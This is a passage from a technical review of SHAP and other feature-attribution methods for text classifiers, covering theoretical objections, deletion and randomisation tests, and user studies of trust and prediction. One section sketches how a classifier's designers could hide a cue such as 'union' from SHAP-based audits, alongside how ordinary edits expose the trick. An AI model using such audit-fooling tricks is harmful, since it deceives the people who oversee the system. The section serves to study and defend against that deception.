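The objection also applies to masked text. Imagine a classifier that labels every review containing "refund" as negative. Without "refund", it labels a review positive if it contains "excellent" and negative otherwise. Take a review that contains both words, and let the payoff be 1 for a negative label and 0 for a positive one:

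| Words present | Label | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Negative | 1 |
| "refund" | Negative | 1 |
| "excellent" | Positive | 0 |
| Both | Negative | 1 |

"Refund" alone guarantees the negative label, so "excellent" is irrelevant. But their Shapley values are 0.5 and −0.5, which makes "excellent" look as influential as "refund".

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) addresses the possible objection that such classifiers are artificial. It reports initial experiments on publicly available classifiers in which Shapley values also gave misleading information about relative importance. Shapley values can also be defended on the grounds that they measure something other than relevance. The −0.5 for "excellent" is true to the classifier in one respect, because the word would have made the review positive if "refund" had been absent. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*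 (2023) supports this defense by noting that Shapley values cannot be computed from the minimal sufficient sets alone.

Later papers in the line of work that raised this objection have moved towards repairing SHAP. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) still called Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the choice of payoff, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) outlines a simple change to the SHAP software. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires a corrected score to be 0 if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

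A payoff that achieves this is 1 if the visible words guarantee the label and 0 otherwise. In the example, "refund" then gets 1 and "excellent" gets 0. For a real classifier, such a guarantee is hard to establish because it has to hold for every possible state of the other words. This payoff also discards the classifier's confidence, which many users of SHAP want to see.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

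Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether an attribution reveals how a model would respond to a change in a feature. Their main theorem has these premises:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the background data.
- If a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function.
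- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the background data include values outside that range.
- The possible models include fairly simple piecewise linear functions, as they do for ordinary neural networks.

SHAP satisfies the first two premises. Under these premises, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the input. One can fix how the model responds to small changes, then adjust its behaviour far from the input, where the background data lie, until the attribution reaches any chosen value. A test based on the attribution alone therefore cannot be guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether raising a feature raises the output, or whether changing the feature affects the output at all.

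The guarantee concerns the worst case over all models that meet the premises. Bilodeau and colleagues say their theory does not rule out that training might favour models for which attributions are informative. They therefore trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, though none on text. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

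The theorem as stated does not cover masked text, because a token is either present or masked and cannot change by a small amount. Bilodeau and colleagues say they could extend the proof to discrete features, but only to those with more than a few possible values. But a simpler argument leads to a similar conclusion for deletions. In a text of two words, a word's Shapley value is the average of its effect alone and its effect when added to the other word. A value of 0.5 is compatible with any effect of deletion, as long as the word's effect alone brings the average to 0.5. For "good" the two effects are 2 and −1, but they could also be 0.5 and 0.5, or −4 and 5.

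Real classifiers may not behave so erratically, and experiments are needed to show how large the problem is for text. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. This can take a lot of computation for continuous features. In their example with ten features, detecting a small response with over 90 percent reliability takes about 20,000 evaluations. But testing how deleting one word from a review changes the classifier's output takes only one extra run.

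## Do the scores describe the model? Deletion tests, agreement and stability

Deleting one word and rescoring the text checks a single attribution. To check SHAP as a method, researchers repeat the deletion over hundreds of texts and compare SHAP's ranking of the words with a random one. They also test it by keeping only the top-ranked words, giving the classifier random weights, and comparing the ranking with words that people have marked as relevant.

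### Four tests of an explanation

Suppose a classifier gives the review "a dull plot but superb acting" a 90 percent probability of being positive. According to SHAP, "superb" counts most in favour of that label, followed by "but", while "dull" counts most against it. The score for "dull" is between the other two in magnitude.

| Words masked | Probability of positive | Drop in percentage points |
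|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | – |
| "superb" | 35% | 55 |
| One word at random, on average | 79% | 11 |
| Everything except "superb" | 86% | 4 |
| "superb" and "but" | 28% | 62 |
| "superb" and "dull" | 52% | 38 |

In the deletion test, removing SHAP's top word lowers the score by 55 points, while removing a randomly chosen word would lower it by 11. A large gap means that the score depends on the words SHAP ranks highest. Researchers often call the drop comprehensiveness. In the keep-only test, a smaller drop is better. Keeping only "superb" nearly reproduces the original score, a property called sufficiency.

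The last two rows show why the order of deletion matters. Many tests rank words by the magnitude of their attributions, as Eggen and colleagues did. In this review, such a test would mask "dull" second, which raises the probability again. The test would then understate how well SHAP identified the words that support the label, particularly in reviews with mixed opinions.

The randomisation test replaces the classifier's learned weights with random numbers and recomputes the attributions for the same texts. If the attributions stay the same, they can't depend on anything the classifier learned. A method that only looked up words in a sentiment dictionary would fail. But passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, because almost any method that uses the classifier's output will give different results when that output changes.

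Comparing SHAP's top words with the words people marked measures plausibility. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) measured both plausibility and faithfulness in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* and found that a high score on one did not imply a high score on the other.

### The circularity objection

SHAP computes attributions by masking words, so a test that masks words may favour it. For a sentence of 15 tokens, exact Shapley values use the model's scores for 32,768 versions of the sentence, one for each possible set of masked tokens. These include every version that a deletion test using the same mask could produce. Methods based on gradients or attention don't use those scores.

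When SHAP and the deletion test use the same marker, the test can miss errors that the marker causes. The SHAP library's film-review example showed that the drop in the score can depend heavily on the marker. If part of the drop is a reaction to the mask tokens themselves, SHAP attributes that part to the words, and a deletion test with mask tokens appears to confirm it. A method that searched directly for the words whose masking lowers the score most would win every such test by construction, but its results wouldn't show whether masked texts reveal how the classifier handles real ones.

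Despite this objection, SHAP can still do badly on deletion tests. A word's Shapley value and the effect of deleting it can even have opposite signs, as they do for "good" in "not good film". A good deletion result therefore still provides some information about the ranking.

Researchers can reduce the overlap between SHAP and deletion tests by masking words with a different token from the one SHAP used, or by replacing them with ordinary words. They can also retrain the classifier on altered texts, or plant shortcuts in the training data and check whether SHAP identifies them.

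### Results from 2020 and 2025

Atanasova and colleagues compared nine versions of explanation methods on BERT, a CNN and an LSTM, training each network five times. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying long film reviews and classifying tweets. In the deletion test, they masked tokens in steps of 10 percent, from 10 to 100 percent, and summarised the loss of F1 score across all the steps.

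Their overall score averages faithfulness with four other properties, including agreement with human-marked words and consistency between similar texts. They tested sampled Shapley values rather than the SHAP library. For BERT, the overall scores (higher is better) included:

| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
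| LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

On film reviews, sampled Shapley values scored worse than random numbers. The reviews averaged 835 tokens, and the method used a fixed number of random alterations, so the estimates may have been too rough. Atanasova and colleagues concluded that gradient methods were best overall. They found the methods that alter the text, including Shapley sampling and LIME, considerably less faithful, even though the deletion test also alters the text.

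Seven of the nine versions got their highest faithfulness scores on the CNN. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that its simpler architecture makes it easier to explain. A method tested on a CNN may therefore not do as well on BERT.

SHAP did much better in the 2025 comparison by Eggen and colleagues, which used BERT classifiers for film sentiment and news topics. They masked the top 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens with mask tokens. For sentences of up to 15 tokens, they could also compute exact Shapley values. The comprehensiveness scores were:

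| Method | Short film excerpts | All film excerpts | IMDb reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.132 | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| The same attention weighted by gradients | 0.209 | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.216 | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.215 | – | – | – |

The scores are smaller than the actual drops because the formula divides by five, although only three deletion levels mask anything. On the short excerpts, a score of 0.216 corresponds to an average drop of 36 percentage points, compared with 12 for random deletion. SHAP's approximation did not measurably lower the score there, since exact values scored almost the same.

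On full IMDb reviews, the gradient-weighted attention method beat SHAP in the deletion test, although it masks nothing and needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. SHAP was better at preserving the prediction when only its top words were kept, with a sufficiency score of 0.179 against 0.208 (lower is better). The limit on SHAP's number of evaluations may have hurt its results on long reviews. The two comparisons differ in too many ways to say why Shapley values performed so differently in 2020 and 2025, but both show that the ranking of methods can change with text length.

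### A faithful account of a poor classifier

In *SHAP in Fake News Detection*, Guettl (2023) ran a wider set of tests on three existing BERT classifiers, using 1,000 texts for each. The first labelled short political statements from the LIAR dataset as true or false with 56 percent accuracy; always answering "false" would have scored 51.5 percent. The second labelled news headlines as reliable or unreliable with 98 percent accuracy, and the third labelled IMDb reviews with 88 percent.

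Guettl masked the tokens with the largest absolute SHAP values in each text, using padding tokens. If Guettl kept SHAP's default mask token for the explanations, the test did not simply repeat SHAP's own masking. The statements and headlines averaged about 24 and 19 tokens and the reviews about 289, so Guettl masked ten times as many tokens in the reviews:

| Texts | Tokens masked | Predictions unchanged: SHAP | Predictions unchanged: random | Accuracy: SHAP | Accuracy: random |
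|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | 5 | 65.2% | 73.5% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Headlines | 5 | 63.1% | 72.4% | 63.5% | 73.0% |
| IMDb | 50 | 68.4% | 85.0% | 66.2% | 79.2% |

On LIAR, deleting SHAP-ranked tokens lowered accuracy barely more than deleting random ones. But SHAP did almost as well on LIAR as on the headlines when measured by changed predictions. Deleting five SHAP-ranked tokens changed 348 of the 1,000 LIAR predictions, while deleting five random tokens changed 265. Accuracy fell little because the classifier was wrong so often that many of the changes corrected errors. Of the 348 changes, 181 turned a right answer into a wrong one and 167 did the reverse, for a net loss of 14 correct answers.

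Guettl infers that SHAP can give meaningful explanations even for a model with poor accuracy. The words SHAP ranked highly did influence the LIAR classifier, but their influence had little to do with whether a statement was true. A reader who saw only the explanations could not know this. The highest-ranked LIAR tokens across the sample were "delaying", "operation" and "attorneys", and it is hard to say whether such words should matter.

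High accuracy doesn't answer the question either. Guettl prints five sample headlines. The two reliable ones end with "the new york times", and the three unreliable ones don't. If that pattern holds across the dataset, a classifier could get many headlines right by recognising the newspaper's name.

The keep-only results depended strongly on the kind of text. With every token masked, BERT gave all the reviews the same label, which matched its original prediction for 50.6 percent of them. Restoring the top ten tokens raised the match to 70.2 percent, while restoring ten random tokens left it at 50.6 percent. For the much shorter headlines, restoring the top ten tokens raised the match only from 49.9 to 59.5 percent, and ten random tokens raised it almost as much, to 56.9 percent. Guettl concludes that the explanations contain enough information to account for the output, but this overstates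 the headline results.

A deletion test can't distinguish a good ranking of tokens from a bad one when masking them in any order would hardly change the score, as with one headline in the news task. The classifier's score was 10.38 for the complete headline and 10.31 with every word masked, so the attributions of its 15 tokens summed to 0.07.

A separate test used one ranking for the whole dataset. Guettl masked the top 20 percent of distinct tokens wherever they occurred, and measured the average fall in the probability of the original label:

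| Texts | SHAP ranking | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LIAR | 0.165 | 0.244 |
| Headlines | 0.406 | 0.170 |
| IMDb | 0.289 | 0.096 |

Here random deletion had the larger effect on LIAR, which Guettl attributes to the classifier's low accuracy. But the random tokens were apparently drawn from the list of distinct tokens, so they may have included common words such as "the" and masked far more of the text. On the headlines, the effect of random deletion jumped from 0.140 to 0.486 when the share of distinct tokens rose from 25 to 30 percent, then fell to 0.210 at 40 percent. Such swings would make sense if only some of the random samples included a few common tokens. Masking equal numbers of token occurrences would be a fairer comparison.

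In the randomisation test, Guettl used SHAP on the same texts with untrained copies of BERT. The rank correlation between the trained and untrained models' absolute attributions was −0.01 for the headlines, 0.01 for LIAR and 0.12 for IMDb. SHAP clearly passed, so it was not highlighting the same words regardless of what the classifier had learned.

### Accuracy and faithfulness across models

Guettl's classifiers differ in their data as well as their accuracy. A comparison of several models on the same data can separate the two. Firmawan and Darnoto, in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (2026), fine-tuned four transformers on IMDb reviews and on tweets labelled as hate speech or not. They then masked the top five tokens in 200 texts from each test set. The table gives accuracy and the average change in the model's confidence,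 both in percent:

| Model | IMDb accuracy | SHAP | Attention | Tweet accuracy | SHAP | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 95.6 | 49.3 | 33.2 | 91.3 | 39.8 | 25.1 |
| RoBERTa | 94.2 | 47.1 | 31.7 | 89.7 | 37.4 | 23.5 |
| BERT | 92.8 | 42.7 | 28.4 | 87.4 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| DistilBERT | 91.3 | 38.5 | 26.1 | 85.1 | 30.2 | 19.7 |

SHAP outperformed attention in every row, in line with the results of Eggen and colleagues. Firmawan and Darnoto's deletion scores rank the models in exactly the same order as accuracy does, which seems to contradict their conclusion that better predictive performance does not necessarily bring more faithful explanations. The order may also have a simpler cause, since a more confident model's predicted probability can drop further when its important words are masked.

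Only their measure of consistency gives the opposite result. They explained 50 neutral sentences, such as "This situation seems difficult to understand", and reported rank correlations for SHAP from 0.64 for DistilBERT to 0.55 for DeBERTa. Their formula compares SHAP with attention, but they give a separate figure for each method, so the figures more likely compare the film-review and hate-speech versions of each model. If so, a low correlation need not be a fault, because classifiers trained for different tasks may use different words.

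There are other reasons for caution. The study has no random-deletion baseline. Only 5.8 percent of the tweets are hate speech, so always answering "not hate" would be 94.2 percent accurate, better than all four models. DeBERTa's reported precision and recall, both about 90 percent, don't fit its accuracy at that rate of hate speech. The IMDb changes are also surprisingly large. Masking five tokens changed BERT's confidence by 42.7 percent on average, whereas masking ten changed only 11.5 percent of its labels in Guettl's test. The markers and classifiers may differ, but the gap is wide enough to make the exact figures doubtful.

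A dementia-detection study is better evidence that accuracy and faithfulness can diverge. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, trained three BERT-based models on transcripts of speech. Two were ordinary classifiers, and the third added a sentence about the patient's diagnosis with a missing word, which BERT filled in. The third model was the most accurate, at 82.9 percent, compared with 80.8 percent for the other two.

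For each model, the researchers used integrated gradients to rank the words that supported a dementia label. Restoring the top 20 percent of those words to a masked transcript should raise the predicted probability of dementia. The probability rose by about 0.08 for the ordinary classifiers but fell by 0.04 for the most accurate model. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suggest that that model's decision may depend on how the transcript interacts with the added sentence, which scores for individual words may not capture well.

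The study shows that the most accurate model can have the least useful word scores. But the accuracy gap is only five decisions out of 240, from 48 transcripts and five training runs, so the study doesn't show that accurate models generally have less faithful explanations. Nobody has yet run the same test with SHAP on these models.

### When explanation methods disagree

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also applied Partition SHAP to their most accurate model and compared it with integrated gradients on 20 tokens. These were the ten with the most positive and the ten with the most negative average integrated-gradients scores. The two methods gave the same direction for 11 of the 20, and their rank correlation was 0.362. Random guessing would match at least 11 directions about 41 percent of the time.

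Both methods highlighted the same broad kinds of words. Many, such as "reach" and "cookie", related to the picture that participants had to describe, and others were conversational words such as "well". But a clinician checking whether a particular word counted for or against dementia could get opposite results from the two methods. Part of the disagreement may come from training, because the integrated-gradients averages covered five training runs and the SHAP averages covered only one.

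Integrated gradients and SHAP measure different things, so both could be accurate even when they disagree. A paper that reports only one method should still explain why it chose that method. This is especially relevant to LIME, which in the 2020 comparison scored above sampled Shapley values for BERT on sentence pairs and film reviews, but below them on tweets.

Agreement does not prove faithfulness either. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts a model's internal numbers into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from those features, and used SHAP to explain the classifiers.

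Xie and Al-Moubayed could also change a feature directly. They increased each of 116 features in turn and measured how far GPT-2's preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. This gave them a measured effect to compare with each attribution:

| Classifier explained | Correlation with strength of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.256 | −0.054 |
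| Small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |

The correlations with strength were modest but statistically significant, while those with direction were not significant. For the small neural network, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with each other (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) more than any of them agreed with the measured effects.

The way the researchers averaged SHAP values may explain much of the failure to match the direction of the effects. Suppose a feature of the linear classifier has a weight of 2, a background average of 0.50 and an average of 0.49 in the test sentences. Its mean attribution is 2 × (0.49 − 0.50) = −0.02, even though increasing the feature always raises the classifier's score. Both averages came from the same dataset, so the sign of their difference is largely due to chance. The linear classifier's weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation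 of 0.410 with the direction of the effects.

SHAP values for individual sentences matched the direction of the measured effects better than the averages did, but their correlations with those effects were only 0.14 and 0.09 among active features. SHAP explained the small classifiers, while the measured effects concerned GPT-2, so even a perfect explanation of a classifier could be a poor guide to the language model.

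Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in ways that should change their sentiment, and found that SHAP traced additions better than deletions. When they added a sentiment-bearing clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the changed features fairly well, with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the score was 0.520, possibly because the deletion spread small changes over many features.

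### New seeds, markers and small edits

In *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, Wu and Ong (2021) trained BERT twice on each of four sentiment datasets, using different random seeds (starting points for training), and compared the two copies' word scores under four explanation methods. The correlations between the copies' scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 for short film reviews and from 0.73 to 0.86 for restaurant reviews. SHAP was not among the methods, and the scores measured only how much a word mattered, not the direction of its effect.

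One method, which traces attention weights back through the layers, was little better than a random ranking at choosing words to delete. Its scores still correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 between copies, so an explanation can be fairly stable without being faithful.

The direction of a word's attribution appears less stable than its importance. In the dementia study, "cookies" had an average attribution of 0.11 in favour of dementia, but the standard deviation across five training runs was 0.19, so the word probably counted against dementia in at least one run. A general claim about BERT classifiers, such as "BERT relies on this word", therefore needs explanations from several trained copies, since explanations from a single copy describe only that copy.

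Changing the masking token is easier, since it requires no retraining. In the planted-shortcut experiment, the choice of masking token strongly affected how often LIME found pairs of tokens. None of the SHAP evaluations in this section repeats its explanations with a second masking token, although Guettl recommends testing other replacements in the deletion tests. Without repeated explanations for a given classifier, readers can't tell how much a ranking depends on the masking token.

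Guettl tested how much small edits to a text change its SHAP values. Software replaced about 10 percent of the words with alternatives that BERT suggested, and Guettl divided the change in the SHAP values by the distance between the numerical representations of the original and edited texts. A large ratio means that a small edit changed the explanation a lot. The highest ratio was 4.81 for LIAR and 0.72 for the headlines. The software failed to produce any edited IMDb reviews.

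Guettl considers these results promising because an earlier study found maximum ratios of 21 and 32 for transformers with other explanation methods. The comparison is weak because Guettl had to triple the permitted distance between texts to find enough edited versions, and because the ratio depends on the units of the attributions. Multiplying every attribution by ten would multiply the ratio by ten without making the explanation less stable. The ratios for headlines may be low only because the attributions are small, as they were in the example where they added up to only 0.07.

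A change in the explanation isn't always an error. If replacing "dull" with "dark" changes how the classifier scores a review, the attributions should change too. A more useful test would be whether the explanation changes after edits that barely change the classifier's behaviour.

### Hiding a cue from SHAP

The operator of a classifier may also want its explanations to mislead. The attack on Kernel SHAP described in the previous section has a simple counterpart for text.

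Suppose a company's moderation system flags every post containing "union". To hide this, its designers make it ignore "union" in any text that contains a mask token and flag such a text only if it contains "stupid". An auditor uses SHAP to explain why the system flagged "that stupid union meeting". The output being explained is 1 for a flagged text and 0 otherwise.

The system flags the complete post because of "union". Every other text that SHAP evaluates contains a mask token, so the system flags it only if "stupid" is visible. The payoff is therefore 1 whenever "stupid" is visible and 0 whenever it is masked, which gives "stupid" an attribution of 1 and "union" an attribution of 0. These are the exact Shapley values, but they don't show the rule that the system applies to real posts.

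A deletion test with mask tokens would mislead in the same way. Masking "stupid" clears the post and masking "union" changes nothing, so SHAP appears perfectly faithful. The randomisation test would not reveal the problem either, because the attributions would change if the auditor replaced the system's rules with random ones.

Ordinary edits expose the trick. The system still flags "that union meeting" but not "that stupid meeting". Replacing a word is safer than deleting it, because designers could also write a rule for ungrammatical text. "That stupid budget meeting" looks like any other post, so the system can't treat it differently without also changing how it handles real posts.

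## What SHAP explanations do for the people who read them

Attributions can describe a classifier accurately and still be no use to the person looking at them. Studies of readers measure at least four outcomes:

- Liking: do readers find the explanation clear, satisfying or convincing?
- Trust: does it make them more inclined to believe the classifier?
- Prediction: can they tell what the classifier will do with a new text?
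- Decisions: do they judge texts more accurately with the classifier's help?

Readers' ability to predict the classifier's output on unseen texts is the closest measure of transparency, because readers who can do this have learned something true about the classifier. How much they like an explanation measures only its plausibility. Trust is desirable only if it is higher when the classifier is right than when it is wrong. Better decisions are the practical benefit most people want, but readers can make them without understanding the classifier. For example, highlights might help a reader find the key sentence in a long review. Results on one of these outcomes don't reliably predict results on the others. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found results were often inconsistent across trust, usability,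 understanding and performance.

### Explanations that people like

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people rate two kinds of explanation for a fake-review detector in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*. One highlighted words, using a method that passes the score backwards through the network. The other was a short account written by a large language model. People rated the written accounts higher on understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and how well they felt the explanations supported their decisions.

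The researchers first interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, then instructed the language model to refer to the same cues, so the accounts matched readers' own reasoning by design. This is a sensible way to make the accounts easy to follow, but the ratings don't show whether they described the detector accurately or helped readers catch more fakes. The survey of the TransSHAP display also measured readers' ratings.

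### The COVID-19 trust experiment

Ayoub, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Combat COVID-19 Infodemic Using Explainable Natural Language Processing Models*, tested whether SHAP increases trust. They collected 984 claims about COVID-19, of which 575 were true and 409 false, and trained classifiers to tell them apart. They then recruited 300 online workers in the United States, assigned 100 to each of three conditions, and excluded those who failed a final attention check:

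| Condition | What participants saw | Participants analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The claim and the classifier's prediction | 84 |
| Text with SHAP | The same, plus a SHAP plot | 80 |
| Text with SHAP, source and evidence | The same, plus where the claim came from and the evidence about it | 80 |

Each condition had ten claims, five true and five false. Participants used seven-point scales to rate their trust in the prediction and their willingness to share the claim with friends or family.

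Trust was higher with SHAP than with text alone (*p* = 0.031), and so was willingness to share (*p* = 0.001). Both were also higher in the third condition than with text alone, but adding the source and evidence to SHAP made no significant difference. Ayoub and colleagues report test statistics without standardised effect sizes. Their statistics imply that the condition accounted for these shares of the variation between participants:

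| Rating | All claims | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the prediction | 4.5% (*p* = 0.004) | 6.2% (*p* < 0.001) | 1.8% (*p* = 0.118) |
| Willingness to share | 8.2% (*p* < 0.001) | 9.0% (*p* < 0.001) | 4.9% (*p* = 0.002) |

These effects are small to medium by the usual conventions. Ayoub and colleagues conclude that explanations improve trust more for false claims than for true ones, but they found no significant interaction between condition and type of claim, so the difference may be due to chance.

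The sharing result is less encouraging, because the condition affected willingness to share false claims too. The question was about sharing the claim, so some participants may have meant that they would share it with the warning that it was false, while others may have meant the claim itself. The ratings don't separate the two.

The wording of the trust question may also have favoured SHAP, because it began "Based on the given explanation" even though participants in the text condition had received only a prediction. No group saw a SHAP plot with random numbers, so the experiment can't show whether trust rose because of the information in the attributions or because a colourful chart looks scientific.

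### Which model the plots explained

Ayoub and colleagues' abstract describes an explainable model based on DistilBERT and SHAP. The paper uses the name DistilBERT for both the standard compressed transformer and a logistic regression trained to imitate BERT. It gives the SHAP formula for a linear model, with log-odds as the units, so the plots most likely explain the logistic regression rather than the transformer.

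Two details in the paper don't fit a linear model over words. It says the attributions came from TreeSHAP, an algorithm for decision trees, and it lists "help" among the words behind both a true prediction and a false one. In a linear model, "help" should push the prediction in the same direction almost every time it appears. Either the lists mix words for and against the prediction, or the features were not simply words.

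BERT was 99.4 percent accurate on the enlarged dataset and the logistic regression 97.2 percent, so they must have agreed on at least 96.6 percent of the claims. They may still have relied on different words. If participants saw the logistic regression's predictions, the plots explained the model that made those predictions, but the experiment provides no evidence about explanations of a transformer.

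### Is more trust better?

Ayoub and colleagues treat the rise in trust as proof that SHAP is effective. Whether the rise was good depends on whether people trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones, and they report no results for wrong predictions. There may have been none, since a classifier that is 97.2 percent accurate has about a 75 percent chance of labelling all of ten randomly chosen claims correctly. If every label was correct, more trust was warranted for every claim, but a display that made people believe any prediction would have done just as well.

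One participant explained their trust by writing, "The predictions confirm my beliefs". Readers like this one judge the classifier by their own knowledge, so they can't judge it on claims they know nothing about, where they would most need help. *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection* (2023) points out that no earlier user study had covered the full range of a detector's results, including true news flagged as false and false news flagged as true.

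### Advice that is sometimes wrong

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had already run such a test on sentiment classification in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* People judged the sentiment of 50 beer or book reviews with advice from a RoBERTa classifier. The reviews were chosen so that the classifier was right 84 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy above 90 percent, so they could not earn one by simply following the advice. Some saw the classifier's label and confidence, and others also saw its most influential words, highlighted using LIME. Each condition had about 100 participants.

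For beer reviews, people were 82 percent accurate working alone and 89 percent accurate when they saw the model's label and confidence. When they also saw highlights, they were 88 percent accurate, which was not significantly different from 89 percent. Overall, highlights made people more likely to accept the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

Overall accuracy can easily hide this effect because the classifier was right about 42 reviews and wrong about only 8. If highlights raised people's accuracy by 2 percentage points on the 42, they could lower it by 10.5 points on the 8 without changing overall accuracy. A moderator who mostly worries about the classifier's mistakes would then be worse off with the highlights.

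Book reviews were an exception. When the classifier was wrong, people who saw highlights did 5 percent better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the classifier's errors on book reviews were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less.

The researchers also highlighted evidence for both labels when the classifier was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. It also did not improve significantly when one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand, although participants clearly preferred these.

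*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed the data and attributed the lack of improvement to the highlights, which gave people almost no new information about the right answer. For example, someone who has read a beer review already knows that it says "excellent".

Explanations can look more successful when a classifier is much more accurate than its users. Bansal and colleagues cite a fake-review study in which people were 51.1 percent accurate alone and 74.6 percent accurate with a classifier's help. But the classifier alone was 87.0 percent accurate, so people would have done better by always accepting its answer.

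For news claims, readers may find the evidence more useful than any explanation of the classifier. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, Sun compared written explanations with and without access to evidence. Participants who reported relying more on the system tended to use its explanations, while those who reported relying less were more likely to use the evidence. This is only an association, and people who already trusted the system may have seen less need to check.

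### SHAP against random highlights

Bansal and colleagues did not test SHAP. Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, did, and they included the random highlights that the COVID-19 experiment lacked. Employees of a data science consultancy each labelled 100 film texts, with words shaded according to SHAP, LIME, attention or random numbers. The texts came from three tasks, one on sentiment and two on film genre:

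| Task | Accuracy: SHAP | Accuracy: random | Seconds per text: SHAP | Seconds per text: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.4% | 95.2% | 10.74 | 11.21 |
| Genre, first pair | 80.4% | 79.9% | 8.74 | 8.79 |
| Genre, second pair | 80.0% | 83.0% | 11.66 | 12.28 |

People were not noticeably more accurate with SHAP shading than with random shading, and on the last task they were less accurate. They were about half a second faster with SHAP on two of the tasks. Nobody labelled unshaded texts for comparison, so some of that difference could come from random shading slowing people down.

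The experiment used only texts that the DistilBERT classifiers had labelled correctly, so it could not measure over-reliance on wrong predictions. The paper also gives inconsistent participant numbers, 100 in one place and 200 in another. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a SHAP plot will improve a reader's judgement of sentiment.

### Predicting and steering the classifier

If explanations make a classifier transparent, people who study them should get better at predicting its outputs. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 173 people and two detectors of fake hotel reviews, a linear model and BERT. People are only about 60 percent accurate at spotting these fakes, while BERT reaches 89.8 percent, so participants could not predict BERT's outputs simply by judging the reviews themselves.

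Participants guessed BERT's label for a review, then edited the review to lower BERT's confidence without changing the experience it described. In 20 training reviews they saw how each edit changed the output and, except in the control group, saw highlighted words as well. Ten test reviews had no highlights, to show what people had learned:

| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Test reviews whose label they changed | Average drop in confidence in the test |
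|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Word weights from a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same, plus the top 20 words for each label | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses of a model's labels, even for the linear detector, whose weights are open to inspection. LIME and integrated gradients gave no lasting benefit in the editing task, even though participants paid attention to the highlights and often edited the highlighted words first.

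People who had seen the word lists changed BERT's label in 31.6 percent of test reviews and lowered its confidence by 23.6 points on average, both significantly more than the control group. The word weights alone had smaller effects in the test, which were not significant at the 5 percent level. Yet people who had seen the lists guessed BERT's labels no better than anyone else. They had learned which words move the score but not how BERT combines all the words in a review, so their knowledge of the classifier, though real, fell well short of simulatability in Lipton's sense.

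The lists came from a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained on BERT's labels for about 13,700 other reviews. The model agreed with BERT 88.2 percent of the time. Ayoub and colleagues' use of a simple model to imitate a more complex one therefore has some merit, provided readers know they are looking at an imitation. A global SHAP ranking might help in the same way, especially if it shows which label each word supports, but Arora and colleagues did not include one.

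Researchers have also replaced the human guesser with a language model, which is much cheaper. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) turned attributions into written statements and measured how much they helped one model predict another's answers to altered questions. Among the attribution-based explanations, those that pointed to whole sentences helped most, and fluently worded explanations did not always help. A language model can keep track of more details than a person can, so the result may not apply to human readers.

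### How people misread highlights

Part of the trouble may be that people misread the highlights. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, coloured the words of 150 review sentences at random and told 50 online workers that the colours showed each word's importance to a sentiment model. The workers then rated the importance of one word per sentence from 1 to 7. Only the word's colour should have affected their ratings.

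Colour did have by far the largest effect, but several other features also shifted the ratings:

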